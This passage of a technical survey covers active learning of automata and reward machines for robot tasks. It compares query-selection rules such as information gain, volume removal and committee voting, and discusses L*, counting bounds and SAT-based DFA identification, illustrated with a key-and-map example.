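Under uncertainty sampling, the robot will choose mkg or kmg, because their labels are as hard to predict as a coin toss, and no label can be harder to predict. All five candidates agree on kmg, so its label leaves their weights unchanged. The scores then stay the same, and the robot can keep choosing kmg forever. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the labeller's uncertainty, which is a full bit for a coin toss.

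Volume removal fails because it measures the drop in total weight before the weights are rescaled. A coin toss has a probability of 1/2 under every candidate, so the update halves every weight. This counts as removing half the volume, even though rescaling restores the original weights.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that this flaw affects preference queries to a robot's user. In their model, the user chooses among K possible movements and usually picks the one with the highest reward. The volume removal score is at most 1 − 1/K, and a question with K identical options reaches that maximum even though its answer reveals nothing.

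The same thing happens with the key-and-map candidates. Suppose accepted episodes have reward 1 and rejected ones have reward 0, and the user chooses each option with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. The user then picks an accepted episode over a rejected one 73% of the time, and chooses either with equal probability if both have the same verdict. Comparing kg with kmg scores 0.46 on volume removal and yields 0.04 bits of information, while comparing kg with itself scores 0.50 and yields none. The 0.04-bit gain is small because this user is unreliable.

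Earlier studies had reported good results with volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues attribute these to the difficulty of the optimisation, because the search for the best question usually stops at a local optimum, which tends to be more informative than the global one. In simulations of four robot tasks with 100 randomly chosen reward functions, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning of the reward than volume removal on every task. Letting users answer "about equal" stopped identical options from getting the top score, and volume removal improved, but information gain remained ahead. These rewards were weighted sums of known features, not automata, but the proof uses only the probabilities of the answers, so it also applies to automata.

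A plain committee vote has a different weakness in that it counts only the automata's verdicts and ignores how reliable the labeller is. If the labeller tossed a coin for kg and mg but judged mkg perfectly, the vote would still favour kg, because kg's two-to-three split is closer to a tie than mkg's four-to-one split. Information gain would score kg at 0 and mkg at 0.72.

Houlsby and colleagues saw both failures in experiments on ordinary classification. Uncertainty sampling and query by committee both did poorly on an artificial data set with a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between the two classes. On another artificial set, without noise, uncertainty sampling matched BALD, as the formulas predict. It also matched BALD on several of the real data sets, which they take as a sign that those had little noise. The subtraction therefore matters little when labels come from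 a reliable program or directly from the environment's reward.

Bonilla and colleagues provide more recent evidence on discrete structures, which are closer to automata. In the task with 50 genes, information gain was clearly ahead after 100 questions, while uncertainty sampling got worse as more questions were asked. However, their uncertainty sampling scored each question only by how unsure the program was about a link in one direction, although the expert could answer that there was a link in that direction, a link in the other direction, or no link. This mismatch, rather than noise, may explain some of the difference.

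Subtracting the noise also requires knowing which episodes are noisy. A learner that wrongly assumed 10% errors on every episode would score mkg at 0.36 bits instead of its true value of 0. In this example it would still start with kg, but it would later treat a coin toss as fairly reliable evidence. Bonilla and colleagues tested several such mismatches, including experts who were noisier than the program assumed or biased in one direction, and information gain did as well as or better than the other rules. They did not test experts who deliberately mislead.

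A well-chosen question also helps little if the learner handles the answer badly. Grand and colleagues had language models propose several questions and picked the one with the highest expected gain. This raised the gain by up to 0.227 bits per question and cut the share of worthless questions from one model, Llama-4-Scout, from 18.5% to 0.2%. Yet that model's score for hitting ships, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03. When a separate program also updated the probabilities of the possible boards and used them to choose shots and decide when to ask, the score rose from 0.367 to 0.764.

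## How many episodes a good choice can save

A yes-or-no label has two possible values, so k labels can separate at most 2ᵏ candidates. A learner with N candidates therefore needs at least log₂ N labels in the worst case. If the candidates are equally likely, it also needs at least that many on average. For A1 to A5 this minimum is log₂ 5, or about 2.32. Identifying each candidate takes a whole number of labels, so the best possible average for five equally likely candidates is slightly higher, at 2.4.

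The robot reaches 2.4 if it starts with kg:

- If the environment accepts kg, A3 and A5 remain. The robot does mg, which A5 accepts and A3 rejects.
- If the environment rejects kg, A1, A2 and A4 remain. The robot does mg, and acceptance means A4. After a rejection it does mkg, which A1 accepts and A2 rejects.

Three of the candidates take two episodes and two take three, which makes 12/5 = 2.4 on average. The robot could instead start with mkg:

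- If the environment rejects mkg, only A2 remains.
- If the environment accepts mkg, the robot does kg and then mg. The two labels separate A1, A3, A4 and A5.

One candidate takes a single episode and four take three, so the average is 13/5 = 2.6.

A robot that picked each episode at random from the five possible ones would need 7.3 episodes on average, because it would often do g or kmg or repeat itself. If it skipped every episode on which the remaining candidates agree and picked at random from the rest, it would need only 2.47. In this example, nearly all of the saving comes from skipping useless episodes rather than from ranking the useful ones. Ranking matters more when the weights differ. If A2 has weight 1/2 and the others 1/8 each, starting with mkg takes 2 episodes on average, while starting with kg takes at least 2.25.

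### Counting the automata

When the learner knows only the events and a limit on the number of states, log₂ N depends on how many distinct languages DFAs within that limit can accept. *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*, by Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit, counts these languages for two events and up to six states. *Counting distinct n-state DFAs* (2024) also lists the figure for seven states.

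| States, at most | Languages over two events | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 1,054 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 57,068 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 3,762,374 | 21.8 |
| 6 | 290,480,170 | 28.1 |
| 7 | 25,784,367,022 | 34.6 |

The 26 languages in the first row include "the last event is a", "every event is a" and "the number of events is even". A learner needs at least 29 labels in the worst case to find the right language among those in the six-state row.

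Adding a sixth state multiplies the number of languages by 77 but adds only about six bits. An upper bound from Domaratzki and colleagues shows why the number of bits grows so slowly. A DFA with n states and k events has 2ⁿ possible sets of accepting states and nᵏⁿ possible transition functions, and renaming the states other than the initial one doesn't change its language. The number of languages is therefore at most 2ⁿnᵏⁿ/(n − 1)!, and the logarithm of this bound grows only a little faster than n. For ten states and two events the bound is 58 bits, and a construction in the same paper gives a lower bound of 45 bits.

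The key-and-map robot reads three events. Over three events, DFAs with up to four states accept 26,659,656 different languages, so identifying one takes 24.7 bits of information. The robot's problem is far smaller because its building allows only five episodes, which these languages can label in at most 32 ways. The two known labels and the designer's rule about extra items leave only the candidates A1 to A5.

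Fica and Otop observe that there is a limit to how much better query strategies can save, because the learner still needs enough information to identify one of exponentially many automata. They therefore give the learner advice before it starts, in the form of rules under which one string of events can replace another without changing the verdict. The rule "kk can be replaced by k" would mean that picking up a key twice counts the same as picking it up once. With this rule, the learner can eliminate the automaton that only counts items without running an episode, because that automaton accepts kk but not k. Wrong advice can stop the learner from ever finding the right automaton.

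### How close greedy splitting comes

Choosing the most even split each time is a greedy strategy, because it looks only one episode ahead. Researchers had often described such strategies as optimal. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, shows that they are not, but also limits how far behind they can fall. If the best possible strategy needs Q* labels on average, the greedy one needs at most

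4 Q* ln(1/P_min),

where P_min is the weight of the least likely candidate. With N equally likely candidates this is 4 Q* ln N.

The guarantee is loose. For A1 to A5, it allows an average of 15 labels, although the robot has only three distinguishing episodes and the greedy choice achieves the optimal average of 2.4. For 1,000 candidates, it allows an average 28 times the optimum.

The proof starts from the fact that if a good strategy exists, some episode must eliminate a lot of weight. Two automata drawn at random according to their weights are the same with probability Σ P(A)², which is 1/5 for five equal candidates. Dasgupta proves that some episode must eliminate, on average, at least (1 − Σ P(A)²)/Q* of the weight. In the example this bound is 0.8/2.4, or one third, and kg eliminates 0.48. The greedy episode always eliminates at least as much as the bound on average, and repeating the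 argument as the candidate set shrinks produces the logarithm.

The proof uses the average weight an episode eliminates because this amount can only fall as the candidate set shrinks. Later work calls this kind of diminishing return adaptive submodularity. For example, mg would eliminate an average of 0.48 of the original weight at the start, but only 0.2 once the environment has accepted kg. The information gain of mg rises from 0.97 bits to 1, so the same proof would not work with that score. The guarantee still covers a learner that ranks episodes by information gain, as long as the labels are yes-or-no and free of errors, because both scores are then highest for the most even split.

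Greedy splitting can do badly because it ignores how one answer affects the usefulness of later questions. The candidates might form several clusters, each easy to search once the learner knows which one contains the correct candidate. Greedy splitting may pass over the questions that identify the cluster because they split the whole set unevenly. It can need many more labels than the best strategy when the weights are very unequal. For any n of at least 2, Dasgupta describes a set of candidates with weights between 1/2 and 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for which the best strategy needs fewer than three labels on average and the greedy one needs at least n/2.

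A more serious limitation is that even the best strategy may need many labels. Suppose a designer knows that exactly two of 100 possible episodes succeed, but not which two. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so the counting bound is 12.3 labels. But the learner has to find both successes, and every order of trying the episodes is equally good, so it needs about 67 labels on average. Dasgupta proves that if the number of successful episodes is fixed at anywhere from two to half of the total, every strategy needs labels for at least one eighth of the episodes on average.

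### Passwords

When only one episode can succeed, learning the task is like guessing a password. There are 2ⁿ⁻² automata over the events a and b that accept exactly one sequence, of length n − 2. For n = 12, that is 1,024 automata. Each has n states, with n − 1 for the successive positions in the sequence and one dead state for any deviation from it.

Angluin imagines a labeller who has not chosen a password in advance and rejects every sequence the learner tries, as long as at least two sequences remain. Each rejection eliminates only the candidate that accepts the sequence just tried. Every untried sequence is still consistent with the answers, so the learner may need 1,023 questions before only one candidate is left.

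No rule for ranking untried sequences helps, because each one separates a single candidate from the rest. With 1,024 equally likely passwords, the first episode provides 0.011 bits, and after 512 rejections the learner has gained one of the ten bits it needs. The learner takes 512.5 episodes on average, so choosing well only halves the 1,024 needed by an agent that tries sequences at random, with repeats, until one works.

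Equivalence queries do not help either if the learner may propose only passwords. The teacher can reject each proposal and return the proposed password as the counterexample, which again eliminates only one candidate. Chase and Freitag (2020) point out in *Bounds in query learning* that one query is enough if the learner may also propose that nothing succeeds, because the only possible counterexample is then the correct password.

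Angluin describes a general strategy of this kind, in which the learner proposes the majority vote, the automaton that accepts whatever more than half of the candidates accept. A counterexample to the proposal rules out at least half of the candidates, so at most log₂ N queries are enough. For A1 to A5, the majority vote is A1, which rejects kg and mg and accepts mkg. A counterexample leaves one or two candidates, and at most one more query identifies the right one. For passwords, the majority vote rejects everything. However, Angluin notes that keeping an explicit list of the remaining candidates is infeasible in most domains.

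### How L* manages without a list

Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm combines membership and equivalence queries without listing the candidates. The version described here follows the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. The learner keeps a set of *access words*, one event sequence for each state it has found, and a set of *test words*, endings that separate those states. Two sequences look alike if, for each test word, appending it to both gives them the same label.

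Suppose the password is ab.

1. Both sets start with only the empty sequence. The teacher rejects the empty sequence, a and b, so all three look alike. The learner proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything.
2. The teacher returns the counterexample ab. The proposed automaton treats a like the empty sequence, but ab succeeds and b alone does not. The learner therefore adds a as an access word for a second state and b as a test word.
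3. Membership queries show that ab leads to a third state. Every other one-event extension looks like the empty sequence, so the learner proposes a three-state automaton that returns to its initial state after a wrong event.
4. This automaton accepts bab, and the teacher returns that as a counterexample. The learner finds that an initial b makes a later ab fail. It adds b as the access word for a fourth state, the dead state, and its third proposal is correct.

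When a counterexample is long, the learner uses binary search to find where its automaton goes wrong. This takes about log₂ n membership queries for a counterexample of n events.

Each access word leads to a different state of the true automaton, so if the smallest correct DFA has m states, there are at most m access words. Each wrong proposal adds at least one, so L* needs at most m equivalence queries. It also needs at most about m²(1 + |Σ|) + m log₂ n membership queries, where |Σ| is the number of events and n is the length of the longest counterexample. For a 20-event password over two events, with counterexamples of up to 32 events, these limits are 22 equivalence queries and 1,562 membership queries. A learner using only membership queries could need 1,048,575 of them, even if it was told that the task was a password, which L* doesn't assume.

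L* needs no candidate set because its queries distinguish states instead of whole automata. With a 22-state automaton, it has only 22 states to tell apart, however many other automata there are. The drawback is that L* fills in its records systematically, without choosing the most informative query.

A newer algorithm, L#, restores some of that choice. It plans each query, event by event, to maximise the expected number of states it newly tells apart. In *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager attribute its advantage over other algorithms mainly to this planning. The best current algorithms still need a number of membership queries that grows with the square of the number of states. The paper also proves that every algorithm that makes only a few equivalence queries needs quadratically many membership queries on some automata. The counting bound, which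 grows little faster than the number of states, is therefore too optimistic for large automata in the worst case.

### Why an equivalence query is hard to get

An environment can label an episode but cannot inspect a proposed automaton, and a person who understands the task may not be able to inspect one either. Hsiung and colleagues, who replace membership queries with preference queries in an algorithm like L*, note that an exact check may be infeasible if the teacher and learner have no shared way to represent the task. When the teacher is a computer program, Fica and Otop point out that no general procedure can decide whether the program and an automaton are equivalent.

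Learners therefore usually fall back on Angluin's substitute, random testing. To be wrong on more than a fraction ε of episodes with probability at most δ, a learner needs

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

tests, rounded up, for its i-th proposal. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first proposal needs 369.

Suppose the first proposal for a ten-event password is "nothing succeeds", and the learner tests it on random ten-event sequences. The proposal will pass all 369 tests about 70% of the time. The statistical guarantee holds, since the proposal is right on 99.9% of the sequences, but an agent that relied on it would never complete the task.

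Engineers often use systematic tests instead. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) explain in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* that any finite set of tests will miss some wrong proposal. The usual guarantee is therefore that the tests expose every error as long as the true automaton has at most k more states than the proposed one. For the password, the proposal "nothing succeeds" has one state and the true automaton has twelve, so k must be 11. The tests must then include all 1,024 sequences, because each could be the only one that works, and this is the exhaustive search that L* avoided.

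Even on ordinary systems, testing takes up most of the interactions with the system being learned, and Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, call it a bottleneck of the field.

### Which tasks split well

Learning a task is like guessing a password when success is rare and a failed episode gives no hint of what went wrong. For example, suppose a robot must do five errands in one exact order and learns only at the end whether it succeeded. There are 120 possible orders, so the robot may need 119 attempts to identify the right one. With eight errands, it may need 40,319.

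By contrast, suppose a robot must bring some unknown subset of ten items, and extra items do no harm. There are 1,024 candidates, as with the ten-event password, but here the robot can bring everything except one item and learn from the label whether it needed that item. Each such episode rules out exactly half of the remaining candidates, so ten episodes identify the subset. The difference in the number of episodes needed comes entirely from whether an available episode divides the candidates evenly.

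Feedback during the episode can make the first kind of task more like the second. If the robot with five errands learns at once when it has chosen a wrong one, it can repeat the part it knows and try another errand in the next episode. It needs at most four failures to find the first errand, three for the second, two for the third and one for the fourth, for a total of ten failed episodes instead of 119. A reward for each correct errand would work just as well.

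Kruger, Junges and Rot's 2026 study uses this kind of feedback in systems such as network protocols, where an invalid message and every message after it produce errors. Their learner stops a query at the first error, since the rest would reveal nothing. Stopping early reduced the number of interactions by about a factor of ten when combined with limited prior knowledge of which messages cause errors, and by several orders of magnitude with strong but realistic knowledge.

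Another useful sign is how many more events it takes to tell two states apart. In A1, at most one more errand before the gate is enough to separate any two states. In a ten-event password, only the complete password separates the initial state from the dead state. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager report that in practical applications one or two inputs are often enough to separate every pair of states. They give a version of L# that learns such systems without equivalence queries. This is encouraging, but the systems they study produce an output after every input. A robot that receives one verdict at the end of a long episode gets much less information, and its task may be closer to a password even if the automaton is small.

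## Keeping a set of candidate automata, and what it costs

A learner can rank episodes only if it has candidates to compare. The key-and-map robot needed only a table of five candidates, but a real learner has to compute its candidates from the recorded episodes, which can take far longer than choosing the next episode.

### Finding one small automaton

The learner can easily fit the labels by building a *prefix tree*, an automaton with a separate state for every beginning of a recorded episode. After kmg (accepted) and g (rejected), the tree has five states, one each for the empty sequence, k, km, kmg and g. It reproduces both labels but has no transition for g after k, so it makes no prediction for the episode kg.

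An automaton with few states must reuse them, so it makes predictions about new episodes. Gold and Angluin showed in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits the observed episodes is NP-hard. Gold's proof was for Mealy machines, which include reward machines. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, found errors in two later adaptations of this proof to DFAs and gave a correct proof for DFAs with an alphabet of only two events.

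A proof by Zhang shows why it is hard to find a small automaton that fits a set of labels. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, describe a version based on graph colouring, the problem of giving each node of a network a colour so that connected nodes differ. Every node and every connection gets its own event. For a connection c between nodes i and j, the labeller accepts "i, c" and rejects "j, c". The same event c gets different labels, so the automaton must be in different states after i and after j. The state reached after a node's event acts as that node's colour. The labeller also accepts the empty sequence and rejects each node event on its own, so the initial state cannot be one of the colours. K colours are therefore enough for the network exactly when some DFA with K + 1 states fits the labels.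 A fast method for finding small automata would also colour networks fast, and nobody knows a method that can always do that.

The problem remains hard even with a reward at every step. Dumitru and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete even when the data consist of a single run over an alphabet of two events, with a label after each event, and that the same holds for Mealy machines. Accepting an automaton somewhat larger than the smallest one does not make the problem tractable in the worst case either. Pitt and Warmuth proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton with at most mᶜ states, for any constant c, where m is the number of states in the smallest one.

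These results concern the worst case, and two kinds of program do well on many practical problems. *State merging* starts from the prefix tree and repeatedly combines two states whose labels do not conflict. It is fast but may not find the smallest automaton. The other kind uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values satisfying a list of logical constraints. The learner fixes a number n, and the solver tries to assign each state of the prefix tree to one of n states without contradicting any label. If the solver proves this impossible, the learner tries n + 1.

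*Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) measured how long this takes on random problems with two events. The method took 80 seconds on average for ten-state targets with 500 labelled strings, and 903 seconds for 20-state targets with 1,000. Wrong labels make the search much slower, because the solver also has to search over which labels are wrong. With 1% of labels possibly wrong, proving that no five-state DFA fitted took 12 seconds on average, while the same proof for seven states took 995. With 2% possibly wrong, the solver did not finish most of the seven-state cases within half an hour.

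### Listing the alternatives

A solver can also supply a whole candidate set. After it finds one automaton, the learner adds a constraint that forbids that solution and runs the solver again. Ulyantsev and colleagues used this method to count how often several smallest DFAs fitted the same data. With ten-state targets and 50 strings, more than one fitted in 99 of 100 cases. The number fell to 43 with 100 strings and to 12 with 250. When data are scarce, a learner that keeps a single smallest automaton is therefore often choosing arbitrarily among equally small ones.

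The solver wastes much of its effort on copies of the same automaton that differ only in their state names. An automaton with n states can appear up to n! times, or (n − 1)! times if the initial state has a fixed name. With ten states and a fixed initial state, that is up to 362,880 copies. Ulyantsev and colleagues keep only one copy of each automaton by requiring the solver to number the states in the order a breadth-first search reaches them.

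They also shorten the list in a way that would be risky for a learner choosing episodes. If no recorded string uses a transition, it can lead to any state without affecting the fit. Their program makes every such transition return to the state it came from. This keeps the list from filling up with automata that differ only in those transitions, but a new episode could test those differences.

The rule can drop the true automaton, as the two-state versions of A3 ("key") and A5 ("either item") show. They differ only in where the event m leads from the initial state, and neither kmg nor g uses that transition. The rule keeps A3, where m changes nothing, and drops A5. Suppose A5 is the true automaton. The robot does kg to separate A3 from A4 ("map"), the environment accepts it, and only A3 remains. The learner then stops, although it has never tested the map without the key. Making a fresh list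 after kg would not help, because kg does not use the m transition from the initial state either.

### Evolving two automata that disagree

A learner can search for a few good candidates that differ instead of listing them all. Bongard and Lipson (2005) did this with evolutionary search in *Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata*. In evolutionary search, a program keeps a population of solutions, copies the better ones with random changes and discards the worse ones.

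Their program evolves automata and strings in turn. It begins with one random labelled string and two equal-sized populations of random automata, which reproduce only within their own population. Each automaton's fitness is the share of known labels it reproduces. If two automata tie, the one that uses fewer states ranks higher. After a fixed number of generations, the best automaton from each population joins a committee of two. Keeping the populations apart makes the two members less likely to be near-copies.

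The program then evolves a population of unlabelled strings. The score of a string s is

f(s) = 1 − 2 |0.5 − (c₁ + … + c_k)/k|,

where k is the size of the committee and c_j is 1 if automaton j accepts the string and 0 if it rejects it. The score is 1 for a tied vote and 0 for a unanimous one. The target automaton labels the best string, and the program returns to evolving automata with one more label.

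As a control, Bongard and Lipson ran the same program with random strings in place of evolved ones. They also compared their program with state merging and with an earlier evolutionary method by Lucas and Reynolds, both of which learned from random strings. The test used 3,720 random target automata with two possible events: 1,200 each with 4, 8 and 16 states, and 120 with 32. The methods received labels for between 1% and 20% of all strings up to a maximum length, which rose from 7 events for the smallest targets to 13 for the largest. A model counted as perfect if it labelled every string up to that length correctly.

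| States in target | Strings up to maximum length | Labels when perfect models appeared | Share of strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 255 | 2 | 1% |
| 8 | 1,023 | 40 | 4% |
| 16 | 4,095 | 204 | 5% |
| 32 | 16,383 | 1,146 | 7% |

The third column gives the smallest number of labels at which at least one run succeeded, provided that at least one run also succeeded at every larger number tested. There were 100 runs at each setting for the three smaller sizes and ten for the largest, so the figures show when success became possible rather than likely. The four-state figure of two labels cannot be typical, because two labels carry at most two bits and picking out one DFA of up to four states generally takes 15.8. Some of the small targets accepted nearly all strings or nearly none, and the preference for small automata probably led the program to the right answer on those.

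The control is better evidence that choosing strings helped, because the two versions differed only in whether the strings were chosen or random. The version with chosen strings found perfect models more often. With random strings, the program did worse than all three other methods on targets with more than four states.

### Why disagreement finds rare successes

Bongard and Lipson found that evolved automata had the largest advantage over state merging on targets that accept few strings. For one eight-state target that accepted about 10% of strings, the evolved automata used 204 labels and labelled 93% of the remaining strings correctly on average, compared with 62% for state merging.

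An automaton that rejected everything would score about 90% on this target, so 93% is only slightly better than a trivial answer and 62% is much worse. The result comes from 30 runs on a single target. The two methods used different strings and also built automata from them in different ways. Because the experiment on unbalanced targets did not include the control with random strings, it does not show how much of the 31-point gap came from the choice of strings.

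Splitting should still help with rare successes. If a target accepts 2.4% of strings, as one standard test language does, a learner needs about 4,167 random strings to get 100 accepted ones. A string splits a committee of two when exactly one member accepts it. Early on, the members are inaccurate and their disagreements are almost random. Once a few accepted strings have made them somewhat accurate, an acceptance by one member is evidence that the target may accept the string too. If each member is equally likely to be right when they disagree, the target accepts half of the chosen strings, compared with 2.4% of random ones.

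The score does not reward finding accepted strings. If a target accepted almost everything, the program would be led to rare rejected strings in the same way. In the experiments with 32-state targets, the chosen strings produced a more even mix of labels than random ones. But the process needs some early successes, and in a password-like task the committee would have no accepted strings to learn from.

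### The price of evolving a committee

With two members, the formula can only give a score of 0 or 1. A string on which the members nearly disagree scores the same as any other on which they agree, so evolution cannot favor near-disagreements and must find a disagreement by chance. Bongard and Lipson expected that more populations would make the score more gradual, but they did not test this. A search that finds no disagreement also does not show that the two automata are equivalent, because it may have missed a string that separates them.

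The program keeps the fittest automata it has found, which may contradict some known labels and so may not be candidates in the strict sense. When two of them disagree about an episode, its label counts against one of them but may not rule out any automaton that fits all the data.

State merging caught up on the 32-state targets. The random generator made most of these accept between 40% and 60% of strings, and in further tests state merging did best on targets that accepted about that share. So the advantage of choosing strings depended on both the size of the automaton and how uneven the labels were.

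Computing time was another limit. Every new automaton has to be run on all the strings labeled so far, so the total work grows with the square of the number of labels. To keep the comparison with Lucas and Reynolds fair, Bongard and Lipson capped the number of times their program could run an automaton on a string. The cap allowed populations of 211 over 211 generations with 40 labels, but only 24 over 24 generations with 3,276 labels. The 3,276-label setting still took about 3.1 billion runs, or roughly 945,000 per label. On the unbalanced 32-state targets, they stopped at 982 labels because the program was too slow. This much computation is worthwhile if getting a label requires running a robot for ten minutes, but not if the learner can get labels with almost no effort.

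### Sampling reward machines from a solver

Shehab and colleagues keep a much larger committee, sampled from a SAT solver's solutions. Their learner receives neither rewards nor events, but it has a model of how the grid works and can look up the probability that the expert takes each action in a given cell after a given history of visited cells.

The inference works because the expert's choice depends only on the current cell and the state of the reward machine. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must have led the machine to different states. Each such pair gives the solver a constraint that rules out any machine that sends both histories to the same state.

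The method begins with all histories up to a short starting length and then proceeds in rounds:

1. The solver finds machines that satisfy all the constraints, and the learner draws a random committee from them.
2. For each member, the learner picks one of the machine's states at random. It then searches for pairs of histories, one step longer than before, that end in the same cell and that this member sends to the chosen state. It collects up to 10,000 pairs.
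3. Every member predicts whether each pair leads to the same machine state or to different ones. The score of a pair is the number of members on the smaller side of this vote.
4. The learner looks up the expert's behaviour for the 250 pairs with the highest scores. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the pair becomes a new constraint.
5. The solver updates its solutions. If they are all renamed copies of one machine, the learner stops. Otherwise it increases the length by one and starts another round.

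Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S|u² are always enough, where |S| is the number of cells and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. The proof cuts out loops, as does the proof of the smaller bound on reachable disagreements. Running the true machine and a learned one side by side on the grid gives at most |S|u² combinations of a cell and two machine states, so any longer history repeats a combination. If the learned machine breaks a constraint from a longer pair of histories, cutting out the loops gives a pair within the limit whose constraint it also breaks.

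For the four-room patrol, with 16 cells and four machine states, the limit is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. In practice, all histories of up to nine steps were enough to identify the machine, and the longest chosen query had 13 steps. The limit guarantees that the search will end, but no program could store every history of 256 steps.

### What the two tasks showed

In Shehab and colleagues' shuttle task, a committee of 100 narrowed the candidates to renamed copies of the true machine by length 12 in all 15 trials. A committee of 50 reached the same result by length 18. The baseline, which drew pairs of histories at random, had produced no useful constraint even at length 20.

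In the patrol task, a committee of 200 far outperformed random queries, and a committee of 100 did nearly as well. By a length of 13, the committee of 100 had identified the machine in 25 of 30 trials, and the committee of 200 had done so in 29. In both tasks, the choice of queries made a large difference and the size of the committee made a smaller one.

The patrol task also provides a comparison with using every history up to nine steps.

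| | All histories | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs that the expert treats differently | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for these pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find the pairs | 27 s | 1,128 s |
| Time in the solver | 7,159 s | 2,417 s |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Memory use fell by a factor of about 170, but total time only halved. The solver ran for 2,417 seconds, spending 2,350 on the starting problem, before the learner had chosen any queries, and 67 on all the later updates. Start-up therefore accounts for two thirds of the total time, and the search for good pairs takes most of the rest. A faster scoring rule would save little time unless the learner could also start from fewer histories, and with fewer histories it would face many more candidates.

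The study measures progress by the length of the histories, which doesn't show how many questions the learner asked. Going from 6 steps to 13 takes seven rounds, or up to 1,750 queries. If every machine appears 36 times among the 1,152 initial solutions, as the true one does, there were only 32 different machines, which five perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could tell apart. Such questions may not have been available at each length, but the learner also asked its 250 questions in a batch, without recalculating the scores between answers. Asking so many questions is little trouble when a program can look up the expert's policy, but a person could hardly answer 1,750 of them.

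### An even split that eliminates nothing

The score of Shehab and colleagues favours pairs of histories that divide the candidate machines in half, as volume removal does for ordinary labels. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the learner can eliminate every candidate that sends them to the same state. But if the expert acts the same way after both, the true machine may still be in two different states that call for the same actions, so the learner adds no constraint and keeps every candidate.

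Let q be the share of the committee that predicts the same state, and treat this share as a probability. Let r be the probability that the expert acts differently when the machine states really are different. The useful answer then has probability (1 − q)r and eliminates a share q, so the expected elimination is

q(1 − q)r.

For an even split this is r/4, at most a quarter of the committee, whereas an ordinary yes-or-no label always eliminates half.

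The pair that splits the committee most evenly may not be the best one, because r can vary from pair to pair. Suppose half the committee predicts the same state for one pair and half predicts different states, but the expert's behaviour would reveal a difference only 20% of the time. That pair eliminates 5% of the committee on average. For another pair, 20% of the committee predicts the same state and 80% predicts different states, and the expert's behaviour would reveal a difference 90% of the time. This pair eliminates 14.4% on average, but the score ranks it lower.

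The learner cannot easily correct for this. The solver infers each candidate's transitions but not its rewards, so a candidate does not yet predict what the expert will do. To get that prediction, the learner would have to solve another problem for each candidate.

In the experiments r may have been fairly high, because the learner had the expert's exact action probabilities and could detect small differences. A learner that estimated these probabilities from recorded behaviour would miss many of these differences. It might also mistake random variation for a real difference, and the resulting constraint could eliminate the true machine. With exact probabilities, ignoring the answer "alike" wastes questions but never eliminates the true machine.

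### How many members, and how different

Shehab and colleagues kept only 10,000 of the more than 150,000 solutions for the shuttle task. The loss is limited because the constraints remain in the solver, so it can still find a missing machine when it runs again. But the learner uses the list to choose its questions, so a poor list leads to poor questions. The first solutions a solver finds are also not a random sample, since many solvers move from one solution to the next by changing only a few values.

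Renamed copies of a machine take up places on the committee but always vote the same way, because renaming the states does not affect whether two histories end in the same state. If the patrol task began with 32 machines in 36 copies each, a random committee of 200 would almost always contain every machine, while one of 100 would miss about one on average. A committee of 32, with one copy of each machine, would give the same votes as one containing every copy. Forbidding copies in the solver, as Ulyantsev and colleagues do, would have reduced the computation needed for voting several-fold.

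When the candidate set is too large for this, a random committee of 100 estimates the vote well. The typical error in the share of candidates that accept an episode is about 0.05. Such errors hardly matter, since an episode with a share of 0.4 provides 0.97 bits, compared with 1 bit at 0.5. Rare kinds of candidate are a greater problem. If 1% of the candidates represent some type of task, a random committee of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the learner may then not test for that type.

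The candidate automata can be made to differ on purpose. In a bachelor's thesis, *Ensemble Techniques for DFA Learning*, Kontos (2025) tested this with committees of 100 DFAs on 20 data sets from StaMinA, a competition for learning models of software. One version merged states of the prefix tree at random and built each automaton independently, which Kontos notes can produce near-duplicates. Another spread the automata over different sequences of merges, and a third also tried to avoid using the same merge twice.

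The third version produced the least varied committee, although it was expected to produce the most varied. On one data set, the average entropy of the vote was 0.83 bits for independent automata and 0.01 for those with different merges, so the latter agreed on almost everything. Their accuracy, averaged over accepted and rejected strings, was 64%, compared with 89% for the independent automata. Automata with different states and transitions can still assign the same labels, as A1 and the three-state counter do in the robot's building. To keep a committee varied, a learner should therefore compare the members' labels on possible episodes rather than their structure.

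Disagreement alone does not make a committee useful either. On another of Kontos's data sets, the independent automata had an average entropy of 0.996 bits, close to the maximum, but their accuracy was 52%, about the same as guessing. Nearly every string split such a committee in half, so the vote would give a learner almost no reason to prefer one string to another. The learner could choose episodes at random until its candidates had something in common. Kontos did not test using the committees to choose new strings, so how well they would guide a learner can only be inferred from their votes.

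### When the true automaton is missing

A committee that contains only small automata can also leave out the true one. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) describes a program that lists the first 20 DFAs that fit, in order of size. The order reflects a reasonable belief that simple tasks are more likely, but stopping at 20 excludes the remaining DFAs entirely instead of treating them as less likely.

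For the key-and-map robot, the smallest candidates are A3, A4 and A5, with two states each. A committee of these three omits A1 ("both items, in any order") and A2 ("key, then map"). All three accept mkg, so its score is zero, even though it is the only episode that can separate A1 from A2.

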